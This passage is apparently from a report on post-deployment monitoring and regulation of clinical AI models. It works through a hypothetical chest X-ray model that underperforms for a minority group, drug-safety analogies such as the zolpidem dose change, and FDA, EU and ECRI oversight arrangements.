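Suppose the hypothetical X-ray model's sensitivity in the minority fell from 0.86 to 0.65 during a year when the hospital installed both a new model version and image-compression software. The hospital reruns the year's 100 minority cases.

| Run | Cases found out of 100 |
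|---|---|
| Same images, same version | 65 |
| Same images, previous version | 66 |
| Uncompressed images, same version | 84 |
| Uncompressed images, previous version | 85 |

The compression accounts for 19 of the 21 lost cases. The hospital can simply stop compressing the images, so retraining the model would be a poor remedy.

The hospital should rerun all 100 cases, not only the 35 that the model missed. A change that flips one result in ten at random would correct three or four of the misses but add six or seven new ones. Rerunning only the missed cases would make this look like an improvement. The hospital should also rerun images from healthy patients, because a change could find more disease by flagging nearly everyone.

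Reruns are less useful if the patients or the disease have changed. Feng, Phillips and colleagues suggest a cause-and-effect diagram, which hospitals already use for other quality problems. Its branches list possible causes, such as covariate shift, concept drift and a change in prevalence. Comparing similar patients before and after the drop in performance helps tell covariate shift from concept drift. A single miss may also be an ordinary error of a working model, with no special cause.

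### What a rerun leaves open

Rerunning a model is much easier than restarting a drug. It puts no patient at risk, and investigators can repeat it many times in an afternoon. The input is also identical each time, whereas a patient's body may have changed between doses. But investigators need the original image and a working copy of the old version of the model, so a hospital should require the developer to keep old versions, especially if the model runs on the developer's computers.

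A rerun can confirm that the model made an error, but not that the error changed the patient's care. In the earlier silent-trial example, the model missed 14 of 100 cases, and radiologists working alone would have found four of those 14. If radiologists working with the model overlook all 14, the model's failure to flag the cases probably caused four of the misses. The reruns look the same for all 14, so they can't show which four. As with the 13 heart attacks, investigators need a comparison, here between clinicians who see the model's output and clinicians who don't.

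For a single patient, a hospital can approximate this by mixing the X-ray in with others and showing it to several radiologists without the system's output. If most of them see the disease, the first radiologist may have missed it because the system didn't flag it, or because they were tired.

A rule that a clinician must check every output doesn't settle the question either. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient safety organisation ECRI, questioned how much protection such checks give. If a radiologist only glances at an X-ray, the hospital doesn't know how often that glance catches a serious error.

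### How regulators respond to a drug's harms

The mildest response is to change the prescribing information by adding a warning or lowering the recommended dose. A boxed warning, like the one for salmeterol, is more prominent. Regulators can also restrict who may prescribe or receive a drug. The FDA first approved thalidomide in 1998, for a complication of leprosy, under a programme that requires pregnancy tests for women who could become pregnant. The last resort is to withdraw the drug, as happened with the painkiller rofecoxib in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

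The sleeping pill zolpidem is a well-known example of a drug with a different recommended dose for one group. In January 2013 the FDA told manufacturers to halve the recommended dose for women, from 10 mg to 5 mg for ordinary tablets and from 12.5 mg to 6.25 mg for extended-release tablets. It asked doctors to consider the lower doses for men too.

By then there had been about 700 American reports of car accidents related to the drug, according to *Application of sex/gender-specific medicine in healthcare*. Such reports can't show how many of the drivers would have crashed anyway. The FDA relied on blood levels instead. Driving simulations and laboratory studies suggested that levels above about 50 ng/mL could impair driving. The FDA's *Risk of next-morning impairment after use of insomnia drugs* (2013) gives the share of patients above that level eight hours after a dose.

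| Dose | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mg, ordinary | 15% | 3% |
| 12.5 mg, extended-release | 33% | 25% |
| 6.25 mg, extended-release | 15% | 5% |

The figures for the 10 mg dose come from about 250 women and 250 men, so chance doesn't explain the difference. But as many women were above the limit on the new extended-release dose as on the ordinary dose the FDA had just called too high. That May the FDA (2013) also warned everyone taking extended-release tablets, at either dose, not to drive the next day.

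### Was the lower dose justified?

Greenblatt and colleagues argued in *Zolpidem and Gender* (2019) that the evidence did not support lowering the dose for women. They agreed that women clear the drug more slowly, at 236 millilitres of blood a minute against 364 in men, and found that body weight didn't explain the gap. But road tests showed no impairment in either sex eight hours after an ordinary 10 mg tablet, and no clinical trial had found more adverse reactions in women. They warned that a lower dose could leave women with untreated insomnia.

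Their clearance figures also suggest that half the men's dose is slightly too low for women on average. Total exposure is the dose divided by the clearance, so women would need about 6.5 mg to match men on 10 mg. With 5 mg, they get 77% of men's exposure.

The FDA's concern, however, was the 15% of women with high levels the next morning. A road test with 30 women would include only four or five of them, and their worse driving might hardly change the average. Trials that found no difference are also weak evidence, because few trials are large enough to detect one. Still, the FDA had shown a difference in blood levels but not in crashes.

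I think the change was a reasonable, cautious starting point because it is easy to reverse, since the new prescribing information lets doctors raise a woman's dose if 5 mg doesn't work. The dispute has continued. No other country had made the same change by 2023, according to *Gender differences in spontaneous adverse event reports associated with zolpidem*, a Korean study, but in January 2026 two women's health research societies, in *Advancing evidence-based regulation*, still cited the change as an example of good practice.

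New advice doesn't always change what doctors do. Kim, Gerlach and Van (2019), in *Predictors of long-term and high-dose use of zolpidem in veterans*, found that doses above the recommended level were common in women who had just started the drug. *Gender Differences in Prescribing of Zolpidem in the Veterans Health Administration* (2019) found that inappropriate prescribing affected women more than men, although its data begin in 2011, before the recommendation changed. A lower recommended dose for women also means that doctors who keep prescribing the old dose to everyone will exceed the recommendation more often for women than for men.

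### The options for a model

A hospital or developer has a similar range of responses, with two that drug regulators lack.

| Response | Nearest equivalent for a drug | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn users | A new warning | The gap is small or uncertain | Busy staff may ignore it |
| Change the threshold for a group | A different dose | The model still ranks the group's patients well | More false alarms |
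| Exclude a group | Advice against use in some patients | The model does more harm than good in the group | The group loses any benefit |
| Retrain | None | There are enough new cases to learn from | The new version needs new evidence |
| Roll back to an earlier version | None | The fault began with an update | Patients lose the update's improvements |
| Switch off | Suspension or withdrawal | The harm is serious, or nobody can find the cause | Every patient loses the model |

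A warning will probably work better next to the result on the screen than in a separate document. With the X-ray model, the radiologist could see a warning that the model misses about a third of cases in patients like this one.

### Changing the threshold

Lowering the threshold for the minority would find more of their cases. It would also add false alarms, but fewer if the model separates sick patients from healthy ones well. The table below assumes that the model's estimates for sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width on a suitable scale. The minority has 100 cases and 4,900 healthy patients a year.

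| Sensitivity | Cases missed | Specificity | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 (now) | 35 | 0.95 | 245 | – |
| 0.75 | 25 | 0.91 | 429 | 18 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 0.88 | 575 | 22 |
| 0.86 | 14 | 0.83 | 838 | 28 |

Matching the majority's sensitivity would find 21 more cases and cause 593 more false alarms. The last six cases would add the most false alarms, about 44 each. The model would flag 18% of the minority's images, compared with 6.6% of everyone else's, and if every flag led to a CT scan, hundreds more healthy people would be exposed to radiation. A hospital might reasonably settle for a sensitivity of 0.75 or 0.80 while it looks for a better remedy.

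The trade-off is much better if the model separates the minority's patients as well as it does everyone else's but gives them all lower estimates. Their specificity at the present threshold would then be about 0.99. Lowering the threshold would bring their sensitivity and specificity to the majority's levels and add about nine false alarms for each extra case detected. A hospital should therefore check specificity as well as sensitivity before changing a threshold.

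Some people will object to a threshold that depends on a patient's ethnicity, and staff may not know the patient's ethnicity or may record it wrongly. If the real cause is an old scanner, the hospital can set the threshold by scanner instead.

### Excluding a group

Excluding the minority as a precaution could deprive people who already get worse care of a tool that still helps them. Suppose radiologists working alone would find 80 of the 100 minority cases. The model flags 65, including 57 of those 80, so it adds eight cases that the radiologists would miss but fails to flag 23 that they would find. If the radiologists act on every flag, the minority is better off with the model as long as the lack of a flag leads them to overlook fewer than eight of the 23.

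A sensitivity of 0.65 is therefore not enough reason to exclude a group. The hospital also needs to know how much its radiologists rely on the model. If it does exclude a group, it should keep running the model silently on that group's images. Otherwise it can't tell when the model has become good enough to use for them, and the developer will have less reason to improve it.

### Retraining and other updates

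Feng and colleagues describe three levels of model update. Recalibration converts the old estimates into new ones, for example by turning every 10% into 15%. Revision combines the old estimate with other facts about the patient, or retrains only the last layer of a neural network. The most thorough option is to retrain or replace the whole model.

Simple updates often work well because hospitals collect new cases slowly, and a complex update can learn chance patterns from a small set. But ordinary recalibration keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk, so it can't fix a model that confuses sick and healthy minority patients. Full retraining might help, although 100 new cases a year is very little to learn from. Training only on recent patients can also make a model lose what it learned from earlier ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

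Every update makes some of the evidence about a model out of date. If only the threshold changes, the hospital can use its logged estimates to work out how accurate the model would have been on past patients at the new threshold. After recalibration, the evidence about how well the model ranks patients still applies. After full retraining, the old audits, reports and charts describe a model that is no longer in use, though what the hospital has learned about its data feed and its staff's habits may still apply.

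### Predetermined change control plans

In the United States, a significant change to an authorised device usually requires a new submission to the FDA. This protects patients from bad updates but also delays good ones. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review certain future changes in advance, so that the company can make them without asking again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts:

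1. A description of each planned change, such as retraining on new data or accepting images from another scanner.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the new version, with pass marks set beforehand.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, including the combined effect of all the changes.

The company should test each new version against both the original and the previous one. Comparing it only with the previous version would allow a slow decline. If each update were allowed to lower sensitivity by 0.02, five updates could take it from 0.86 to 0.76 without any of them failing. A version that misses its pass mark must not go into use. The company may test it again only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

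A plan can also help a subgroup that the first version served badly. For example, the company can plan to retrain the model once it has more data on that subgroup, and then extend the model's authorised use to include it. But a plan covers only changes that the company foresaw, so an urgent repair for an unexpected fault may still need a new submission.

The FDA reissued its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. In August 2026, an international forum of device regulators finalised principles for similar plans elsewhere, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

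### What to retest in each subgroup

The FDA asks companies which high-risk subgroups they will test and how they will keep specificity from falling too far when sensitivity rises. It lets each company propose the number of patients and the passing criteria. A company could therefore propose a test with too few minority patients to reveal a problem, and the FDA's reviewers would have to notice that the sample was too small.

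A hospital should retest sensitivity, specificity and calibration in every group on its list, including groups that had no problem before. Feng's team warns that an update can improve a model's average performance but still make it worse for some patients.

Running both versions on the same images makes this easier. Suppose the new version finds 24 minority cases that the old one missed, and misses three that the old one found. Sensitivity rises from 0.65 to 0.86, and a split this uneven would almost never occur by chance. The hospital should still look at the three new misses, because they may have something in common. None of the images should have been used in the retraining.

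Showing that an update did no harm takes more cases. If the two versions disagree on 6% of cases, a hospital would need about 150 minority cases for an 80% chance of showing that sensitivity has not dropped by more than 0.05. The X-ray model's owners could get these from 18 months of stored images. They could then run the new version silently beside the old one for a few weeks to check that it works with the live data feed.

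The FDA also asks whether companies will rerun past patients' data on the new version and tell users about important differences. Rerunning the data could matter a great deal to the 24 patients whose disease the old version missed, if nobody has diagnosed them since. The new version will also flag some healthy people, so the hospital should decide beforehand whom it will contact.

### Who can suspend a model

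Schabacker wants hospitals to decide, before they introduce a device, who has the authority to intervene. Health Data Management divides this authority into three decisions: overriding one result, suspending the device across a unit, and declaring it safe to restart. Drills can test whether the arrangements work.

For the X-ray model, the rules might look like this.

| Trigger | First response | Who decides |
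|---|---|---|
| A result looks wrong for one patient | Ignore the result and report it | The radiologist |
| More than 35 flagged images in a day, or none | Suspend the model at once | The senior radiologist on duty |
| A chart signals a decline in one group | Have a second radiologist read that group's images while staff investigate | The monitoring team |
| An audit confirms sensitivity below 0.75 in any group | Change the threshold, exclude the group or suspend the model | A named senior doctor |
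| The repaired model passes its tests | Restart it | Someone who did not make the repair |

The model normally flags about 18 images a day. If the images arrive evenly through the year, the daily count would exceed 35 by chance less than once in 20 years, so the radiologist on duty can act without waiting for a committee. A fall in one subgroup takes longer to confirm, and the second reader protects those patients in the meantime.

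Fixing the triggers in advance makes it harder for anyone to explain away bad results. This is especially important when the person who decides also chose the model or paid for it. If a model's performance declines at many hospitals, Feng and colleagues think the regulator should be able to suspend its licence.

Suspending a model can also do harm, and Balendran and colleagues warn against disabling one without trying to correct it. Suppose the X-ray model helps radiologists find 90 of every 100 majority cases instead of 80. Switching it off for a month would leave about 16 more majority patients undiagnosed. The gap in the minority accounts for fewer than two extra misses by the model a month, so adding a second reader for minority patients would be a far better response. If the model adds almost nothing to what radiologists find on their own, the hospital loses little by switching it off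 during the investigation.

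## Who has to monitor and who does it

Rules for suspending a model help only if someone monitors it, and few laws require hospitals to do that. Most legal duties after approval fall on the companies that sell drugs and devices, and drug companies' duties are stricter.

### Drug companies

Until 2007, the FDA could ask a company for more studies of a drug already on sale but had little power to require them. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which Congress passed that year after the withdrawal of rofecoxib, lets the agency order studies when there is a known or suspected serious risk. The FDA may order an observational study only if spontaneous reports and its health records network, Sentinel, would not answer the question. It may order a trial only if an observational study would not be enough. The FDA used this power in 2011 to order the asthma inhaler trials. A company that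 refuses can face fines of up to $10 million. The same law required the FDA to build Sentinel, with access to the records of 100 million patients by July 2012.

In the EU, a company must submit a risk management plan before a new drug goes on sale. The plan lists known risks, suspected risks and "missing information", which usually means groups that the trials barely included, such as pregnant women or people with kidney disease. The company must also explain how it will fill those gaps. If the same rule applied to X-ray models, a developer that had tested its model on 12 minority cases would have to say so and propose a way to collect more.

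### Device makers

Most clinical models that regulators oversee are medical devices, so drug rules don't apply to them. The table compares the main duties.

| Product | Regular duty after approval | Extra studies |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs, US | Report adverse events; safety report every three months for three years, then yearly | The FDA can order a study or trial |
| Drugs, EU | Safety report every six months for two years, yearly for two more, then every three years | Part of the risk management plan, or a condition of approval |
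| Devices, US | Report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days | The FDA can order surveillance under section 522 |
| Devices, EU | Follow a surveillance plan; safety report every one or two years for all but the lowest-risk devices | Clinical follow-up, unless the maker can justify leaving it out |
| Devices, Great Britain | Much the same as in the EU since 16 June 2025 | Methods set out in the surveillance plan |

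American device rules are mostly reactive. Manufacturers must investigate complaints and report serious events, but they aren't routinely required to measure how accurate their models are in use. Hospitals must report deaths linked to a device to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but reporting malfunctions is voluntary. These reports go into the FDA's MAUDE database, which seldom reveals missed diagnoses.

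Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is the closest American equivalent to the power over drugs. The FDA can use it for a moderate-risk or high-risk device if, for example, a failure would probably cause serious harm or many children will use the device. The surveillance normally lasts up to three years. For the hypothetical X-ray model, three years at one hospital group would provide about 300 minority cases, enough to detect a sensitivity of 0.80 instead of 0.86. But surveillance is required only if the FDA orders it, and the FDA would need some reason to pick that model.

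European makers must collect data on every device, whether or not anybody complains. Their periodic reports must also estimate the number and characteristics of the device's users, and that number is the denominator American incident reports lack. However, the EU rules do not require a table of sensitivity by subgroup. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making the reports less frequent.

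### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring what this monitoring needs. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include most diagnostic software, to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. The Act also requires the system's instructions to state, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people.

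These duties are not due to apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028, because amendments in 2026 postponed the start from August 2027. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would remove most of the Act's direct requirements for medical devices, leaving device law to regulate them.

The Act will also require hospitals to monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions, tell the provider about risks and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That minimum is too short for a hospital that waits a year for later diagnoses.

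Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up a national commission on AI in health care in September 2025 to advise on a new regulatory framework. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, describes how the UK, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight from approval to real-world use during 2026. Developers now face conditional authorisation and monitoring duties, and he warns that patients will benefit only if somebody enforces and pays for the monitoring.

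### Software outside device law

Much of the software in American hospitals has none of these duties, because it is not legally a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists what Congress excluded in 2016:

- software for running a hospital, such as billing and scheduling tools
- wellness apps that have nothing to do with diagnosing or treating disease
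- electronic patient records
- software that only stores, transfers, converts or displays certain data
- decision support that gives a professional a recommendation and lets them check the basis for it independently

The last exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so the X-ray model would be a device, but a tool that suggests a drug dose from a patient's notes might not be. The FDA also doesn't usually review models that a hospital builds for its own patients, and it didn't review Epic's sepsis model.

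The EU excludes less. A European hospital can make and use its own device without the usual certification, but it has to review its experience with the device and correct any problems.

The gap matters more as hospitals adopt AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded conversations and are often sold as administrative tools. In a survey by the patient safety organisation ECRI, scribes were the AI tools respondents had encountered most often. A scribe that leaves out an allergy can do as much harm as a faulty device, but if the software isn't a device, its maker has no duty to report the error to the FDA. *ECRI Urges Congress to Strengthen Regulatory Transparency* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ECRI made a similar complaint to a House subcommittee about the lack of mandatory reporting for products that the FDA does not regulate.

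Other rules cover part of this gap. Since January 2025, makers of certified health record software have had to show users information about the predictive tools they supply, including how the makers tested them for fairness. But according to ECRI, a proposed federal rule known as HTI-5 would remove more than half of the certification criteria, including requirements on decision support. A 2024 anti-discrimination rule required hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts, starting in May 2025, to find and reduce discrimination from the decision tools they use, but it did not set how many patients they should check.

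Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He argues that these models should be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

### Where the 9% figure comes from

Dolin and colleagues write that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools include a plan for surveillance after deployment. The figure comes from Muralidharan and colleagues' 2024 review of public FDA documents on 692 AI devices authorised from 1995 to 2023. About 62 of the documents (9.0%) contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance.

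The share of devices with some kind of surveillance plan is probably higher than 9%, because a company can have a plan without mentioning it in the public summary, and a plan can consist of something less than a prospective study. But a plan to count complaints would do little for the X-ray model's minority patients, so the share whose makers measure accuracy by subgroup could well be lower than 9%. Companies don't have to publish their plans, so nobody outside them can tell.

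### The FDA's 2025 request for comment

On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked for advice on measuring the real-world performance of AI devices. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the topics included performance measures, data sources, monitoring tools and triggers for reassessment. The agency received more than 100 comments, which the trade publication MedTech Dive sorted by author.

Device companies did not want a new monitoring framework. AdvaMed, their main trade group, argued that duplicate requirements could harm safety and innovation, and that existing quality rules already provide for surveillance. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes comments from the Medical Device Manufacturers Association explaining that those rules cover feedback, complaints, faulty products and improvement. Olympus added that manufacturers already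 study device logs and complaints.

The industry is right that two separate reports on the same fault would help nobody. But existing rules mainly require a company to have a process, not to find out which unflagged patients were ill, and logs and complaints reveal few of those patients. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association also suggested that locked models, which don't change by themselves, may not need monitoring after release. The kidney model in Toronto was not learning from new patients, but it still failed when a file format changed.

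Hospitals agreed that AI devices need monitoring but wanted vendors to do it. The American Hospital Association (2025) asked for standards requiring vendors to measure performance, set thresholds for further checks and tell users the results. It also proposed new fields in the incident reporting form, including one for a mismatch between the patients in the training data and those the device now serves. The American College of Surgeons also put the responsibility on vendors.

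The hospital association wanted the FDA to exempt decision support, partly because hospitals often build such tools for short-lived problems and may use them for only six months. A full regulatory file would be excessive for such a tool, but exempting all decision support would also exempt tools that thousands of patients depend on for years, including some that the hospitals control.

Patients asked for things that neither side had emphasised. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, wanted monitoring to count extra visits, extra tests, delays and distress. Dan Noyes, who advises on health-care AI and has a chronic illness, wrote that "approval is not the finish line". He wanted to know when AI had contributed to a decision about his care and when the model had been updated, and he asked for tests across diverse groups. Counting extra tests would be especially useful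 for the X-ray model, which produces 4,900 false alarms a year, because an accuracy figure doesn't show what happens to those people afterwards.

In the FDA's funding law for 2026, Congress gave the agency 90 days to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee AI devices after deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### The 2026 paper on generative devices

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance, changes no rules, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. By September, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices but none that use generative AI, a spokesperson told MedTech Dive.

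The FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A tool that gives a doctor a long-term risk score is near the bottom of the scale for independence, and one that changes a prescription by itself is at the top. Before release, a company would test the device on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks) and then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, perhaps with a silent trial. After release, the options include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of outputs and watching for drift. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA also asked how makers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies should divide this work.

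Generative devices make it harder to divide monitoring duties because the company selling the device may not control the model inside it. A developer might build a discharge-summary tool on a general model from another company, which then updates that model. The FDA asks how device makers should detect such changes. Device makers could require notice of updates in their contracts and rerun a fixed set of cases after each one, but a hospital buying the finished tool would have to rely on them to do so.

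The most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the FDA's device centre has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. She adds that the monitoring might require new legal powers.

For the X-ray model, this would be a bad trade. A developer can discover a sensitivity of 0.80 in the minority group from stored images without harming anyone. If the developer discovered the same problem after release, the model would already have missed about 14 extra cases. The argument is better for a device that holds open-ended conversations, because no collection of stored questions can cover everything that patients will ask. Even then, the trade is reasonable only if someone actually does the monitoring. Drug regulators have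 made a similar trade with accelerated approval, and Congress had to give the FDA more authority in 2022 because some companies were slow to finish the required confirmatory trials.

The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Provider groups again asked the FDA to hold developers responsible, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supported the two scales but feared that a grid would create sharp boundaries, so that a small difference in how a company described its device would bring much heavier duties. It wanted requirements to rise gradually with risk.

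ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth, argued that the FDA should compare a device with the care a patient would get without it. In a rural area, that may be a six-month wait or no care at all (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). A model that finds 65 of 100 cases looks poor beside a radiologist who finds 80, but much better where there is no radiologist. This comparison is a reasonable way to decide whether a device should be available, but a weaker argument for monitoring it less, because a place without a radiologist has nobody to catch the 35 cases the model misses.

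Some outside the industry welcomed the focus on monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that current standards are too loose and that vendors don't always keep their products working well. The Paragon Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, also argues for targeted surveillance because some AI failures take time to appear.

Firm rules for generative AI devices are probably some way off. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance took years longer. The agency's discussion paper on generative AI devices could follow the same path, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

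### The ECRI contract

The FDA has also begun to pay for monitoring. On 18 November 2026 Marcus Schabacker, the head of ECRI, said that his organisation had won an FDA contract to develop a way of evaluating AI devices in hospitals. Health Data Management reports that he did not give the contract's value or timetable, or name any hospitals. ECRI (2026) formally announced the award on 3 December.

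According to a Taiwanese news report, *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026), hospitals across the United States will be invited to join an advisory group and supply 12 months of data from real use. ECRI will test some of the devices in its own laboratories, and a public website will show the results to regulators, makers and hospitals. Over 1,600 AI devices have been authorised, according to the same report, so ECRI will have to choose a small share of them.

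Whether this helps minority patients will depend on how many hospitals use the same product. Suppose 20 hospitals, each taking 5,000 chest X-rays a year, run the same version of the X-ray model. In 12 months they would together have about 100 minority cases, which is enough to detect a sensitivity of 0.65 but less than half the number needed to detect one of 0.80. Some diagnoses from the last months would also arrive after the year ended. A public website could still be very useful if it showed the number of cases next to each result, so that readers didn't take a result from a small sample as evidence that a device is safe.

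ECRI runs a separate reporting network, which has collected reports of problems with medical technology since 1972 and now explicitly accepts reports on AI. Reporting is free and confidential. ECRI's staff investigate each report, tell the sender what they found and warn makers, hospitals and regulators about hazards. The network also takes reports on tools that are not devices, including reports of errors caught before they reached a patient.

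ECRI's survey suggests that many errors go unrecognised. Of 124 respondents, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% weren't sure. About 11 people said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These figures are not error rates, since nobody counted how often the respondents' hospitals used AI, and people who had seen problems may have been more likely to answer. But if about a third of respondents can't say whether they have seen a wrong output, a voluntary reporting network will miss many errors.

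### Programmes already running

Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where Embí now works, has built the Vanderbilt Algorithmovigilance Monitoring and Operations System (VAMOS). It gives the people who oversee the hospital's models a shared view of each model's performance and is meant to help them decide who should act when something changes. Sharon Davis, one of its designers, earlier led the nine-year study of kidney injury models, which showed why tracking AUROC alone is not enough.

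In a 2025 *JAMIA Open* article, the design team described how they worked with staff to design VAMOS. The article does not measure how many failures the system catches or whether patients do better. Designing with staff is still worthwhile because an alarm is no use if no one feels responsible for it.

The American College of Radiology runs Assess-AI, a registry that pools data from many sites. It compares a model's output with the radiologist's report on the same scan, and records details such as the patient's age and the scanner. Each site can see how its results compare with others'. The registry is far cheaper than an audit because specialists don't have to do any extra reading.

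The registry's weakness is that it measures agreement with radiologists, who also miss cases. In the earlier examples, radiologists working alone found 80 of every 100 cases. The X-ray model flagged 76 of those 80 among the majority of patients and 57 of 80 among the minority.

| | True sensitivity | Agreement on cases radiologists report, working alone | The same, if radiologists report only what the model flags |
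|---|---|---|---|
| Most patients | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Minority | 0.65 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

When radiologists read independently, both figures are too high, but the gap between the groups is obvious. When they rely heavily on the model, their reports also omit the cases it misses, so the gap no longer shows. A registry could guard against this by having some scans read without the model's output. It would also need every site to record ethnicity, or whatever feature defines the minority, in the same way.

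The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It has seven parts: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, continuing quality checks, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. It advises hospitals to monitor higher-risk systems more closely. The guidance is voluntary, and hospitals can ignore it without losing their accreditation. Because hospitals take the Commission's standards seriously, making even the quality checks compulsory would probably change hospital practice more than publishing another set of principles.

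Practice varies widely among hospitals. In a 2023 survey that Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs*, 65% of American hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with more money were more likely to have made these checks.

### Who should do the work

Each side in the dispute is right about what the other one has.

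| | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The model, its old versions and its test data; customers at many sites | Patients' later diagnoses; knowledge of how staff use the output |
| Hospital | Diagnoses, patient groups and control over local equipment | Access to the model's workings; often staff and enough cases |
| Shared network | Enough cases to study small groups | Its own source of money; data in one format |

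If the law made only the makers responsible for monitoring, they would have to report sensitivity without knowing which unflagged patients were ill, and they would have a commercial reason not to look closely for problems. If it made only the hospitals responsible, a large academic centre could do the work, but a rural hospital could not and might stop using the model or keep using it without checking it. The American Hospital Association says that many rural and safety-net hospitals have not adopted AI tools because they lack staff and resources, so a heavy monitoring burden could widen the gap between them and better-resourced hospitals.

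In 2024, FDA advisers debated whether makers or health systems should be responsible for generative devices. Drug safety offers a way to resolve this, because the party responsible for a drug doesn't have to hold the data used to monitor it. A drug company is responsible for its product, but health plans hold the records and the FDA pays for the network that searches them. Similarly, the maker of a clinical model could be responsible for analysing its performance and publishing the results by subgroup. Hospitals would supply diagnoses for a sample of patients in a standard format, and an independent body would combine the data so that the maker couldn't choose which hospitals to include.

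The cost of monitoring looks manageable when many hospitals share it. At $200 an hour, the 25-hour audit of 500 X-rays would cost $5,000, or five cents for each of the 100,000 images that the invented hospital group processes in a year. A hospital with 5,000 images would pay a dollar per image for the same audit. If the maker added the cost to its price, every customer would pay in proportion to use. The total cost would be higher because somebody also has to prepare the data, protect patients' privacy and investigate alarms. But these costs are also mostly fixed, so each hospital would pay less by sharing them.

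### What smaller hospitals can do

A small hospital can't measure the model's sensitivity in a minority group from five cases a year, but it can notice if the model stops working. With 5,000 X-rays a year, the invented model would flag about six patients a week. A week with no flags would happen by chance less than once in ten years, so it is a good reason to call the maker. This check needs only a count from the log. It would catch a broken image feed, but not a decline in one group.

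The hospital needs partners to monitor the model's performance in subgroups. If 20 small hospitals used the same model, they could split an audit of 500 unflagged images from minority patients. Each would re-read 25 images, which takes 75 minutes. One audit would find only about four missed cases, but the hospitals could combine results across years as long as the model version stayed the same. A larger hospital that already monitors the model could run the analysis, and a registry could do it for imaging tools.

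The best time to ask for help is before signing a contract. A small hospital could ask the maker for:

- results by subgroup, with the number of cases behind each one
- the names of similar hospitals that use the model
- notice before each update, and the right to go back to the old version
- logs that last at least as long as diagnoses take to arrive

Schabacker gives buyers similar advice, comparing the disclosure he wants from makers to the nutrition information on food. One small customer has little power to insist on this disclosure, but a purchasing group that buys for several hundred hospitals has much more. It could refuse to buy a model whose maker won't say how many minority patients its testing included.
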